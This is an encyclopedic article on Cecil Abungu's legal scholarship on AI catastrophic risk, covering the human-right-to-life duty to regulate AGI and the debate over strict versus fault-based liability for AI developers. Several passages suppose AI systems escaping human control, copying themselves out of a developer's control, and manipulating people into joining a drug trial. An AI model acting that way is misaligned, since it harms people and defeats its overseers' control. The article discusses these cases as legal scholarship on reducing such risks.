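# Cecil Abungu on the law of existential and catastrophic risk

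## Abungu's work and the field of existential-risk law

Cecil Abungu is a legal scholar, trained in Kenya and the United States, who studies how law can reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). This work belongs to a young field of legal research on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Lawyers in this field ask which existing rules bear on such risks and which new ones might help. Abungu has written on the human right to life, liability for harm, and the options open to the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

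Abungu earned a first law degree at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and then a master's at Harvard Law School. According to *Cecil Abungu*, a profile page from the Institute for Law and AI, Abungu is also working on a PhD at the University of Cambridge and coordinates the ILINA Program, which trains Africans to do research on AI safety. ILINA runs a fellowship in which recent African graduates attend a seminar and then do mentored research on AI and global catastrophic risk. The organisers asked donors for enough money to pay each fellow $12,000 in the ILINA Program's appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*.

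Abungu has also had two research affiliations, one with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), formerly the Legal Priorities Project, and one with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Abungu listed both in December 2024 but only LawAI in April 2026. These affiliations are weak evidence of where a given paper came from, so each paper's origin needs to be checked separately.

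### The writings

The body of work is small, and much of it is joint. In order of date:

- **2020, student paper.** Abungu, in *How Democratic Culture Is Affecting the US-China Race to Develop AI*, summarised a paper that won an award from RAILS, a society for the law of robotics and AI. Its target was the claim, popular with technology executives testifying in Congress, that democratic debate and regulation hand China the lead. Abungu thought the disadvantage negligible at most, partly because many AI tools need less data than the claim assumes.
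- **2021–22, journal article.** Abungu (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Discrimination in Developing Countries*, argued that the best remedies for discrimination by algorithms rest on institutions most developing countries lack: public statistics on how protected groups fare, watchful civil-society groups, and a regulator willing to act.
- **2023, forum essay.** Abungu posted *By failing to take serious AI action ...* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The essay suggests that American inaction on AI may breach international law, and it concerns the treaty duty to protect life.
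- **Late 2023, preprint.** Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argued that some Global South countries could matter a good deal to the governance of catastrophic AI risk. The three contributed equally.
- **Early 2024, forum essay.** *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace ...* is a case against strict liability, a rule that would make AI developers pay for harm regardless of fault. Abungu answered readers' comments as "we", so it was probably a joint piece.
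- **December 2024, policy paper.** Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, set out six dangers for those countries. The other authors were Duncan Cass-Beggs, Aquila Hassan and Raqda Sayidali.
- **May 2025, think-tank piece.** Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, called for African governments to build their own expertise.
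- **February 2026, preprint.** Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, proposed ways to test AI systems for dangers that arise under African conditions. There were nine authors.
- **April 2026, journal article.** Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, dealt with the American law of negligence and injuries that autonomous AI agents cause. Abungu wrote it alone.

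The reference list of *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) also lists Abungu as the seventh author of *Voice and Access in AI*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

The tort article is the most substantial piece of law here that Abungu wrote alone, and it covers personal injury, not existential risk. In its examples, a hospital's AI scheduler wrongly postpones a cardiac patient's surgery, and a home agent turns on a stove while the resident sleeps. Abungu didn't set out to answer whether reasoning built for such cases also applies to a catastrophe.

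The Legal Priorities Project funded the discrimination article through a 2020 summer fellowship. The 2023 preprint is better described as ILINA work, since all three authors listed ILINA as an affiliation and only Abungu also listed the Project. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the 2024 policy paper, and the Brookings Institution published the 2025 piece. The 2026 preprint has nine authors, of whom five belong to ILINA and five, mostly the same people, belong to the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. That hub grew out of a partnership between the university and the Global Center on AI Governance. The tort article appeared in the *Journal of Tort Law*, and LawAI later posted *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* on its site.

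No publication can be found from Abungu's work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and his profile there, *Cecil Abungu*, lists none. Nor can one be found from his fellowship project at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) under Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who was also on the Project's board. LawAI describes the fellowship project as work on the core issues behind AI's safety, security and ethical risks, and lists no resulting paper.

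### How the field arose

Researchers at Harvard founded the Legal Priorities Project. In a review of its work in 2022, the Project dated its inception to late 2019, before Abungu's 2020 fellowship. Its founder, the law professor Christoph Winter, wanted legal scholars to choose their questions differently. In the Project's research agenda, *Legal priorities research*, Winter and colleagues (2021) argued that ranking causes by importance matters in legal research and that scholars neglect it. They chose four areas to work on: artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and research on how to do this kind of research. They listed space governance and animal law as candidates for later.

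In a 2021 Hear This Idea interview, *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, Winter explained that the aim of ranking legal questions was to find the world's biggest problems and then ask what law could do about them, which differs from finding the biggest problems in law. The Project gave special weight to the distant future, a position known as longtermism, though a scholar could rank questions without doing so. Winter thought that whoever ranks them should be open about the assumptions behind the ranking.

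Winter and a colleague, Eric Martínez, had also surveyed law professors about future people. The professors thought that people living more than a century from now should get roughly the legal protection that people alive today receive, but estimated that the law gave those future people about a third of what it should. The gap was wider than for animals, the environment or foreigners. This is decent evidence that legal academics are sympathetic to future people, but their views on remedies deserve less trust because they rated environmental law as more useful to future generations than law as a whole, which includes environmental law.

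This sympathy can have little practical effect even when it is written into a constitution. In the Hear This Idea interview, Winter drew on a working paper by Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler that found 81 constitutions protecting future generations. Two of the paper's examples are Nigeria and South Sudan, whose constitutions provide for funds for this purpose that were never set up. Winter thought protection was strongest in practice in countries such as Germany and Brazil, where it grew out of environmental rights. Abungu had made a similar point about discrimination, that a legal right does little if nobody collects the statistics or brings the case.

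Those two constitutions are also about as close as this literature comes to African thinking about future generations. Abungu seems to have planned a deeper study. The CSER profile and an older version of the Institute for Law and AI's page both list "traditional African thought on the long-term future" among Abungu's recent research subjects. The current LawAI page doesn't, and no publication on the subject can be found. That is a pity, because the Project has mostly used surveys to study whether other cultures care about future people. A study of African traditions could have added the reasoning behind such views to the survey ratings.

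Winter also complained that people debate AI policy without first checking what the law already requires, and gave endangerment law as an example. An arsonist who burns down an empty house may face extra punishment because the fire might have put someone in danger, even though it happened not to. Winter suggested that the same logic might already apply to building transformative AI without making sure that it won't go horribly wrong. Abungu's essay on the right to life and the article on negligence do follow Winter in this, since both start from law already in force. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* encourages the same approach by inviting projects on using existing legal standards to prevent catastrophic or existential risks.

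The Project turned to AI soon after the agenda. In 2022 it had the equivalent of about six full-time staff and spent about $1.1 million. It announced that AI risk would become more central in 2023 and that it would write more for policymakers. It later changed its name to the Institute for Law and AI, roughly between late 2023 and December 2024. Abungu's affiliation is still the Legal Priorities Project in the preprint of late 2023, but it is the Institute for Law and AI in the policy paper of December 2024.

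Researchers outside the Project have also worked on existential-risk law. Arvidsson's (2023) doctoral thesis at City, University of London, *Safeguarding the Far Future*, proposed a legal intervention against existential risk in response to the controversy over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

### Bliss's study of the lawyers

John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, describes *Existential Advocacy* (2024) as the first empirical study of lawyers for future generations. Bliss interviewed 53 people and observed the Legal Priorities Project from the inside. Lawyers for social movements usually speak for a marginalised community, whereas these lawyers' clients don't exist yet. Bliss wanted to know how the lawyers decide what would work and how they can answer to such clients.

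On the first point, Bliss found a distinct way of working and named it the "priorities methodology". The lawyers use formal procedures to choose their goals and then their strategies. They try to get the largest effect for their effort and to guard against their own cognitive biases. They also value admitting uncertainty and welcome dissent from colleagues.

The second point is hard to resolve because, as one interviewee noted, future generations can't object to what their lawyers do in their name. Lawmakers told the advocates that they faced more immediate threats. Outside critics say the movement draws attention away from injustices that people suffer now. Bliss also expected problems with the method itself, because careful ranking by a small group is hard to combine with mobilising a large movement.

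The Project gave Bliss a one-year residency and listed the article among its own academic papers. That access probably makes the account of how these lawyers reason more reliable. But Bliss's interviews and observation don't measure whether the lawyers' formal ranking picks better targets than an ordinary lawyer's judgement would.

Abungu's work does not fit neatly into Bliss's picture. Its concern with catastrophe comes from this movement, but the 2024 policy paper focuses on people alive today in countries with weak institutions and recurring wars. Their governments and civil-society groups can give their views. This makes the accountability problem much less severe, though it does not settle how much those governments can do.

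### Existential risk, catastrophe and misalignment

The movement defines existential risk as extinction or any other event that would permanently ruin the prospects of later generations, for example by bringing about an irreversible future of immense suffering. Estimates of the risk vary widely. Bliss cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, including a one in ten chance of one caused by AI. Bliss also cites William MacAskill, who suggested a total below one per cent.

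Some scholars, including Cremer and Kemp (2024) in *Democratising Risk*, object to the concept of existential risk. They argue that the dominant approach defines it as the loss of vast amounts of future value, and that this definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions most people don't share. The objection matters in practice for lawyers because a court or a legislature would need a reason to adopt a contested philosophy.

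A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale, whether or not humanity survives. In the 2023 preprint, Abungu and colleagues took this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would count, even if the survivors rebuilt. The definition does not depend on any view about the value of people not yet born, so most of Cremer and Kemp's complaint does not apply to it.

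Ireri and colleagues set a much lower threshold in 2026. They define "severe AI risks" as risks of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or of economic damage equal to five per cent of one country's GDP. The second measure matters for Africa because OpenAI and Anthropic define the worst economic harms in hundreds of billions of dollars, so a disaster could wreck a small economy without meeting their definitions. Under the GDP measure, damage of $5 billion would qualify in an economy of $100 billion.

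An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. The 2023 preprint instead defines misalignment as a mismatch between the system's goals and human values. A system that faithfully serves a dictator can be misaligned under the preprint's definition even though it does what its user intends.

### Two meanings of "highly capable AI"

Abungu's main term for systems that could cause a catastrophe has changed in meaning. In 2023 Abungu and colleagues defined a highly capable system by three conditions borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Such a system outperforms the best humans at high-level tasks, makes and carries out plans based on a model of the real world, and has strategic awareness. For Carlsmith, strategic awareness means roughly that the system understands what it could do by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

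Abungu and colleagues used a less demanding definition in their December 2024 paper. There the term covers systems that perform economically valuable tasks at or above human level, which they expected the leading models to reach in five to ten years. They also predicted that such systems would plan and pursue long-term goals with little human help, but did not make this part of the definition. The definition no longer required strategic awareness, so software that did the work of every call centre in Nairobi without any understanding of power would partly meet it but fail the 2023 one.

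Each definition suits its paper. The 2023 argument is about misaligned systems that might cause a global catastrophe, and Carlsmith's conditions describe systems that could seek power against their makers' wishes. Only one of the six dangers in the 2024 paper depends on misalignment. The others, such as lost export income or more destructive wars, could come from systems that follow instructions exactly. Applying the 2024 forecast of five to ten years to the 2023 definition would therefore attribute to Abungu a prediction about power-seeking AI that Abungu never made.

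The timetable was also cautious about autonomy. By April 2026 Abungu was writing about agents that companies had already begun to release, citing an AI system that had run a small shop for a month and OpenAI's agent for general computer tasks. Instead of the category "highly capable AI", that article uses a scale from zero to four, based on how much human oversight an agent needs. It covers levels three and four, where oversight is minimal or effectively absent.

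## The human-rights duty to protect life as a duty to regulate AI

In the 2023 essay on the right to life, Abungu argued that the United States may already be breaking international law by failing to regulate the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The argument is based on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the United States ratified in 1992. Article 6(1) of the treaty recognises that every human being has a right to life, requires the law to protect that right and prohibits the arbitrary taking of life. Abungu wanted to give people who lobby the US government for AI rules another argument.

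Article 6(1) does not mention companies, foreigners or future threats. Abungu takes all three from the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the treaty, mostly from its 2018 guidance on the right to life, *General comment No. 36*. Such guidance doesn't bind states, though the International Court of Justice said in the *Diallo* case (2010) that it gives the Committee's interpretations "great weight". Abungu's argument is therefore about as strong as the Committee's reading of the treaty, much of which the United States rejects.

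### Four premises and the American reply

Abungu started from four premises. All the major human-rights treaties oblige states to protect life. Under the ICCPR, this duty can extend to people in other countries. It covers what private companies do, and a state can breach it before anyone has died.

Under the UN Human Rights Committee's guidance, states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private actors. They must also regulate activities on their territory, including corporate activities, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. They may violate Article 6 even if a threat never results in a death.

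The US State Department rejected the premises about foreigners and companies in its *Fifth periodic report submitted by the United States of America* (2021). The treaty protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the department read the "and" literally, so a person must meet both conditions. On companies, it found nothing in the treaty's text or negotiating history that obliges a state to exercise due diligence over private threats. Abungu replied only that American disagreement doesn't excuse the United States from complying. That is correct if the Committee has read the treaty properly, but his reply gives no reason to think the Committee has.

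The objection about foreigners is weaker than it seems. A catastrophe of the size Abungu had in mind would kill people in the United States as well as abroad, so the United States would owe the duty to its own residents even on its own reading. The objection about companies is much more serious. Private companies are the ones trying to build AGI, so the argument fails if American officials are right on this point.

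The UN Human Rights Committee told the United States in 2014 to accept that the treaty sometimes applies outside its territory, and repeated this in a later review. Christof Heyns and Yuval Shany, then two of its members, defended the "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" test in an interview with Ryan Goodman, *Human Rights, Deprivation of Life and National Security*. They pointed out that the Committee had already applied this approach to drone strikes and foreign surveillance. In those cases the government itself was acting, whereas a government that fails to restrain a company's research is further removed from any eventual death. It is unclear whether the Committee would call that impact "direct". The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted states' duties to people abroad more narrowly. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), it refused to let young people in Portugal hold 32 other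 countries responsible for the effects of those countries' emissions.

### What the government knew

According to Abungu, a complainant would have to show that the danger is foreseeable, that one can reasonably expect the US government to know about it, and that adequate preventive measures exist.

To show that the US government was aware of the risk, Abungu relied on what he called a "smoking gun". The White House's 2023 update to the national plan for AI research listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among long-term risks. Abungu considered two replies the government might make. The first was that this wasn't its official position, which Abungu thought hopeless because the report came from a White House office. The second was that "existential" meant something less than death. Abungu was less sure that this reply would fail, but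 noted that the British government seemed to use the word to mean death.

The sentence in the research plan shows that officials had heard of the risk and thought it worth listing, but not how likely they thought it was. The phrase "long-term" would help the government's lawyers more than Abungu's side. Abungu also used the sentence to establish foreseeability, so it supports two of the three elements. The only other evidence Abungu gave for foreseeability was that the US government knew OpenAI and others were trying to build AGI.

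Abungu seems to have seen that this might not be enough, because the essay also applies a stricter test from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family blamed the police for not stepping in. The European Court held that a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps against it. The family lost because the Court was not persuaded that the police should have recognised such a risk. Abungu reasoned that if AGI passes this test, it must also pass the Committee's looser one.

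European judges have relaxed the test in ways that help the case for a duty to regulate AI. They have accepted that the duty can protect the general public as well as identified people. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), where a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip had killed 39 people in the slum beside it, they treated the risk as immediate although it had existed for years. But experts had warned the authorities about methane at that tip two years before the explosion, and nobody could have given the US government such a specific warning about AGI in 2023.

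Abungu suggested that a risk is "real" if it is self-evident to ordinary people and widely recognised by experts. He admitted that some respected experts thought this one a "crackpot idea", but argued that ChatGPT had made AGI seem much more real to the public, policymakers and experts, and that its release in November 2022 therefore triggered the American duty. This is the weakest step in the essay. Public opinion has some relevance, since the test includes what the authorities ought to have known. But Abungu needed evidence that AI might escape human control and kill people, and a chatbot that writes good prose is only evidence that AI is progressing.

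### Rising seas as the nearest precedent

The UN Human Rights Committee has twice ruled on a slow and enormous threat to life, and both times the claimants lost on Article 6. *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020) concerns Ioane Teitiota, whom New Zealand deported to the low-lying Pacific country of Kiribati. The Committee accepted that rising seas would probably make Kiribati uninhabitable. It still found no violation, partly because Teitiota estimated that this would take 10 to 15 years, which would allow Kiribati and other states to protect or relocate its people.

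The UN Human Rights Committee reasoned similarly in *Billy v Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders whose homes were flooding. Australia had finished A$15 million of coastal works on one island and scheduled more on others. The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to private life and their culture, but not their right to life.

These decisions count against Abungu's argument. The Committee agreed that the harm was likely, which most governments wouldn't concede about AGI, and even that was not enough. But in Teitiota's case the Committee asked only whether New Zealand's courts had made a clear error, which is a lenient standard. Time to intervene is also more useful against the sea than against a misaligned AI system. Australia can raise a wall as the water rises, but once an AI system has escaped control, it may be too late to start regulating,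 so a state may only be able to protect people before that happens.

Abungu could also have used a passage that appears in both decisions. The Committee wrote that the submergence of an entire country is "such an extreme risk" that living conditions there may violate the right to life before the country is submerged. This suggests that the size of a threat can affect how early the duty applies. Duncan Laki Muhumuza, dissenting in Teitiota's case, similarly argued that waiting for frequent deaths before accepting that a risk is high enough defeats the purpose of protecting life.

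Some lawyers think the Committee got *Billy* wrong. Barrett and Gupta (2022), in *Why Did the UN Human Rights Committee Refuse Broader Protections*, criticised the Committee for borrowing a strict test from deportation cases. They preferred the "reasonably foreseeable" test of *Portillo Cáceres v Paraguay*, where the Committee found a violation over pesticide spraying. A commentator on the Völkerrechtsblog likewise thought that the Committee had blurred this test. Barrett and Gupta aren't neutral, since their clinic supports the Committee's Canadian member, who co-wrote the separate opinion they praise. Even the looser test may be of limited help, because in the Paraguay case a man had died and his neighbours had fallen ill.

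### Later rulings

Courts have since become more willing to find that a state broke the law by regulating too little. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court ruled for an association of older Swiss women because Switzerland lacked an adequate legal framework for cutting emissions, including a national carbon budget. This is close to Abungu's complaint about AI. But the Court based its ruling on the right to respect for private and family life and chose not to decide the right-to-life claim. It said such a claim requires a threat that is serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable and reasonably close in time.

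*Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025) supports Abungu's argument better because the Court did find a violation of the right to life. For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of Campania where about 2.9 million people live. The residents didn't have to prove that the pollution had caused any particular illness, and Italy couldn't use scientific uncertainty about the pollution's exact effects as an excuse. However, the uncertainty about AGI is greater, because the waste was already in the ground and AGI may never exist.

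The International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025 offers a way around the American objection about companies. The court found that customary international law requires states to take diligent care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private emitters. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, so such a duty wouldn't depend on how one reads the ICCPR. But the opinion is advisory, the judges could draw on decades of agreed climate science, and someone would still have to argue that the same duty applies to AI.

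### How much the duty would demand

Abungu's argument is stronger on preventive measures. The essay cites a 2020 European judgment that requires states to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity. The Court had used the same list in the rubbish-tip case. Abungu thought that any government could do this much for AGI, and that the Committee would probably agree.

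One reader objected that such a duty would be very onerous, and asked whether the United States must prevent every death in the world that it could. Abungu didn't quote the UN Human Rights Committee's answer to this, which is that states owe only reasonable measures that "do not impose disproportionate burdens on them". Requiring the few companies able to train the most advanced models to hold a licence would probably meet that standard, but a ban on AGI research might not, since the burden could be very large and the size of the risk is in dispute. The limit makes the duty more believable, but it also makes it easier for a reluctant government to argue that it has done enough.

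The same guidance could support a narrower case. The Committee told states to take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to private groups. It also opposed developing autonomous weapons until someone has established that their use would respect the right to life. A complaint that the US government lets companies release AI that helps people make biological weapons would fit the passage on weapons of mass destruction well, and it would not require proof that AGI is coming.

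### What a complaint could achieve

Individuals can't bring this case because the United States has not joined the protocol that allows individual complaints, and in 2021 it told the Committee that it was not considering joining. Abungu therefore turned to complaints by other states, which the United States has accepted under Article 41.

The procedure is weaker than the essay suggests. Only a state that has accepted Article 41 can use it, which excludes most parties to the treaty. That state first writes to the United States, which has three months to reply. If the two haven't settled the matter within six months, either can take it to the Committee. The Committee checks that the complainant has exhausted available domestic remedies, then tries to broker a friendly solution in closed meetings. If this fails, the Committee reports the facts and attaches each side's submissions. It can then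 appoint a five-person conciliation commission under Article 42, but only if both states consent. The commission can offer only findings of fact and views on a possible settlement.

Abungu wrote that the Committee could only make recommendations. In a dispute between states, it can't even rule that the United States broke the treaty. At the time of the essay, no state had ever used the procedure for such disputes, and Abungu conceded that the first to try would have to be "bully-proof".

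Abungu replied that international embarrassment can move governments, and that the argument would at least draw attention to the risk. The American record on this treaty gives little support to the first point, since the Committee has criticised the US position on people abroad for years without changing it. The Committee's regular reviews look like a better way to draw attention than a complaint. They don't depend on someone brave enough to bring a case, and the Committee already uses them to ask about technology companies. Its questions for the 2021 report included one about Facebook and privacy. The US State Department protested that many of the questions fell outside the treaty, but supplied some of the information anyway.

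Abungu was more worried about strategy. Accusing the United States of breaking international law might antagonise the policymakers other advocates are trying to win over, and opponents could present AI regulation as something foreigners want to impose on Americans. Abungu didn't know whether a friendly or a combative approach would work better and assumed people should try both.

### Foreseeability in 2026

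It is now much easier to show that Washington knows about the danger, because people building the technology have warned it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training.

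A warning doesn't prove that the risk is real and immediate, and American lawyers could point out that Amodei opposes a general pause. The proposals give more support to Abungu's argument about preventive measures. They resemble the licensing and supervision that the essay called for, and a rule is harder to call disproportionate when the head of a company it would bind is asking for it. The administration disagrees. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies being regulated.

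American policy has also changed in a way that helps the legal argument. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, recounts that an executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and that Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The United States could have cited the order while it was in force, much as Australia cited its sea walls, but it now has less to cite.

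Martin and Kelly made a different legal argument in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (October 2025). They thought the plan increased the danger from AGI by encouraging an arms race and removing regulation. They relied on the precautionary principle, which calls for action against an enormous harm even when its probability is uncertain, and did not accuse the United States of violating the right to life. They wanted a new treaty on AGI.

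The precautionary principle avoids Abungu's biggest difficulty, because a risk doesn't have to be likely or close for the principle to apply. But it comes from environmental law, and Martin and Kelly said only that it is "surely applicable" to AI. Abungu's approach could supply part of the argument for applying it to AI. The Committee has already told states to pay due regard to precaution when environmental harm threatens life, and in the Campania case the European Court took a precautionary approach to the right to life itself. A lawyer bringing Abungu's case today would do better to start from these two sources than from the release of ChatGPT.

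## Liability for harm caused by advanced AI

Tort law lets injured people directly sue the AI companies responsible, whereas a human-rights complaint can affect those companies only through their governments. In early 2024 Abungu argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety advocates were wrong to ask for strict liability. One commenter asked for the views of "Cecil and Marie", so Abungu's co-author was probably Marie Victoire Iradukunda, who also led the December 2024 policy paper with Abungu.

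A company that is strictly liable pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it breached a duty of care, which in American law usually means it was negligent. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is.

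Under either rule, the claimant still has to show that the defendant caused the harm. That can be hard with AI, because someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI system.

### The proposals Abungu was answering

The essay's targets included the Legal Priorities Project, where Abungu was an affiliate. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate*, Arnold (2023) asked Congress on the Project's behalf to make AI developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Criminals who use AI for such attacks often have little money, and courts may decide that their crimes break the chain of causation to the developer.

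The essay also reported that the Project wanted strict liability for the misuse of stolen or openly published models, but Arnold had offered a choice between this and a duty to keep models secure. The essay left out the recommendation closest to Abungu's own concerns, which was strict liability when a model acts on its own, for example by copying itself out of its developer's control. It did acknowledge that the statement also recommended legal duties, including duties to test models for dangerous capabilities and to monitor and report harm after release.

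In its *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology, asked the European Commission for strict liability for general-purpose AI and for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The institute argued that courts know too little about such systems to decide how much care is enough. For all other AI it recommended fault-based liability with a reverse burden of proof, which is the rule Abungu prefers for the most dangerous systems.

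Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, made the most ambitious proposal. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argued that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the developer ran the standard safety tests but not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands. A strictly liable developer pays even if it was not negligent, so it has a reason to consider the whole risk beforehand.

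Even strict liability gives a company no reason to prevent a disaster from getting worse once the damages would already bankrupt it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argued that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after a "near miss" that could easily have been far worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, which the drug company never wanted. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company would pay for their injuries and also for having risked a much larger disaster.

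Weil's position hasn't changed since. Harvard Law School's notice for a February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists strict liability, punitive damages, and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Fairness to careful developers

Abungu and the co-author first argued that strict liability is unfair and achieves less than its supporters hope. Nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave, so a developer could take every precaution and still have to pay. They compared this situation with indirect discrimination, where a practice harms a protected group although nobody intended it. Most legal systems let the accused justify the practice before a court decides on liability. Abungu and the co-author thought AI developers deserved the same chance. They also rejected strict criminal liability, though none of the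 proposals above asked for it.

The comparison supports only part of their position. A practice challenged as indirect discrimination usually has to serve a legitimate purpose, and it is not enough that the employer was careful. But the employer normally has to prove that purpose, so the comparison is decent support for reversing the burden of proof.

One commenter, a practising lawyer, pointed out that somebody always bears the cost of an accident, whether the developer, the victim, an insurer or the taxpayer. Abungu accepted that any rule will be unfair to someone, but thought strict liability "unreasonably unfair" because it ignores the circumstances. The lawyer's argument is stronger, at least when the victim is a bystander who had no part in the decision to use the system and no share in the profits.

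The same lawyer raised a more damaging objection. If an AI system caused someone to break a leg, at a cost of $50,000 to $100,000, few people would litigate the workings of a complex AI system for that sum, even if the developer had to disprove fault. For harms of this size, the lawyer argued, developers would be immune in practice unless they were strictly liable. Abungu replied that technical research, including work by Google DeepMind, could help to define developers' duties, and that a judge need only be more convinced than not. This reply explains how a claimant might win but doesn't address the lawyer's point that few would find it worth suing.

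On deterrence, the authors said they had never heard of a company giving up a lucrative activity for fear of strict liability. They accepted that strict liability can make products safer, but thought that very high duties of care would do the same. They answered the objection that judges can't set such duties for AI by saying that American courts have coped with engineering evidence about a chainsaw and complex medical and actuarial evidence.

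AI is probably a harder case than chainsaws. The Future of Life Institute argued in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that even machine-learning experts would struggle to explain why a general-purpose system produced a particular output. Weil worries that the best known practices may not be good enough, in which case the responsible choice may be not to release the system. Lawmakers could impose a duty not to release such systems. But if only a safe system satisfies the duty, almost any serious accident will show a breach, and the rule becomes hard to distinguish from strict liability.

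The authors made the converse point about American product liability. It is supposedly strict, but the claimant must prove that the product was defective, which the authors considered much the same as proving fault. Van der Merwe and colleagues partly agree, describing American product liability as a mix of rules that varies from state to state.

### Tigers, dynamite and nuclear reactors

Supporters of strict liability often compare AI with things already subject to it, such as trains, nuclear power and blasting with dynamite. Abungu and the co-author objected that nobody explains which similarities matter. They wrote that AI, unlike the usual comparators, is autonomous. They added that dynamite has already caused harm and everyone recognises its dangers, whereas experts disagree about whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Courts have also justified strict liability partly by reasoning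 that defendants impose risks for their own benefit, whereas AI might benefit society enormously.

The essay was mistaken about autonomy. Wild animals act on their own, and the essay mentions keeping them as an abnormally dangerous activity. The Future of Life Institute had also listed employers' liability for what their employees do. Another commenter thought that autonomy strengthens the case for strict liability, because a court can't make the AI system itself pay.

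The disagreement among experts is a better objection, at least for a judge applying existing law. Under the test Weil uses, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and carries a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. The essay claimed that Weil accepted that advanced AI was very unlikely to qualify. Weil replied in the comments that this misrepresented his view. He had conceded that courts applying existing doctrine mechanically probably wouldn't treat AI development as abnormally dangerous, but he thought the evidence of catastrophic risk justified extending the doctrine. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether judges should extend it.

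Legislators have more freedom. Congress set up a liability scheme for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, before any serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. The act also capped what the industry would have to pay. Weil rejects a cap for AI because he wants liability to prevent catastrophes as well as compensate victims. Without a cap, his proposal is harder to win support for than the nuclear precedent suggests.

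### Making the developer disprove fault

Abungu and a co-author preferred fault-based liability with a reverse burden of proof for cases where nobody acted with clear malice. The developer would have to pay unless it could show that it was not at fault. This is sensible because the developer holds the test results and training records.

They said this system already applies to airlines, which is only partly right. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which covers international flights, an airline is strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident up to 151,880 special drawing rights (an international reserve unit), or roughly $200,000. The airline can reduce this amount only if the passenger was partly to blame. Above that amount, it can avoid paying by proving that it was not negligent or that a third party was solely at fault.

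The convention itself is a better model for Abungu than the essay's version. The claim for a broken leg would fall below the threshold, so the injured person could collect without any dispute over fault, which meets the lawyer's objection. Developers could still defend themselves against large claims. The analogy has another problem because passengers choose to fly. People on the ground hit by wreckage are more like the bystanders AI might harm, and Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes aircraft owners strictly liable for injuries from wreckage.

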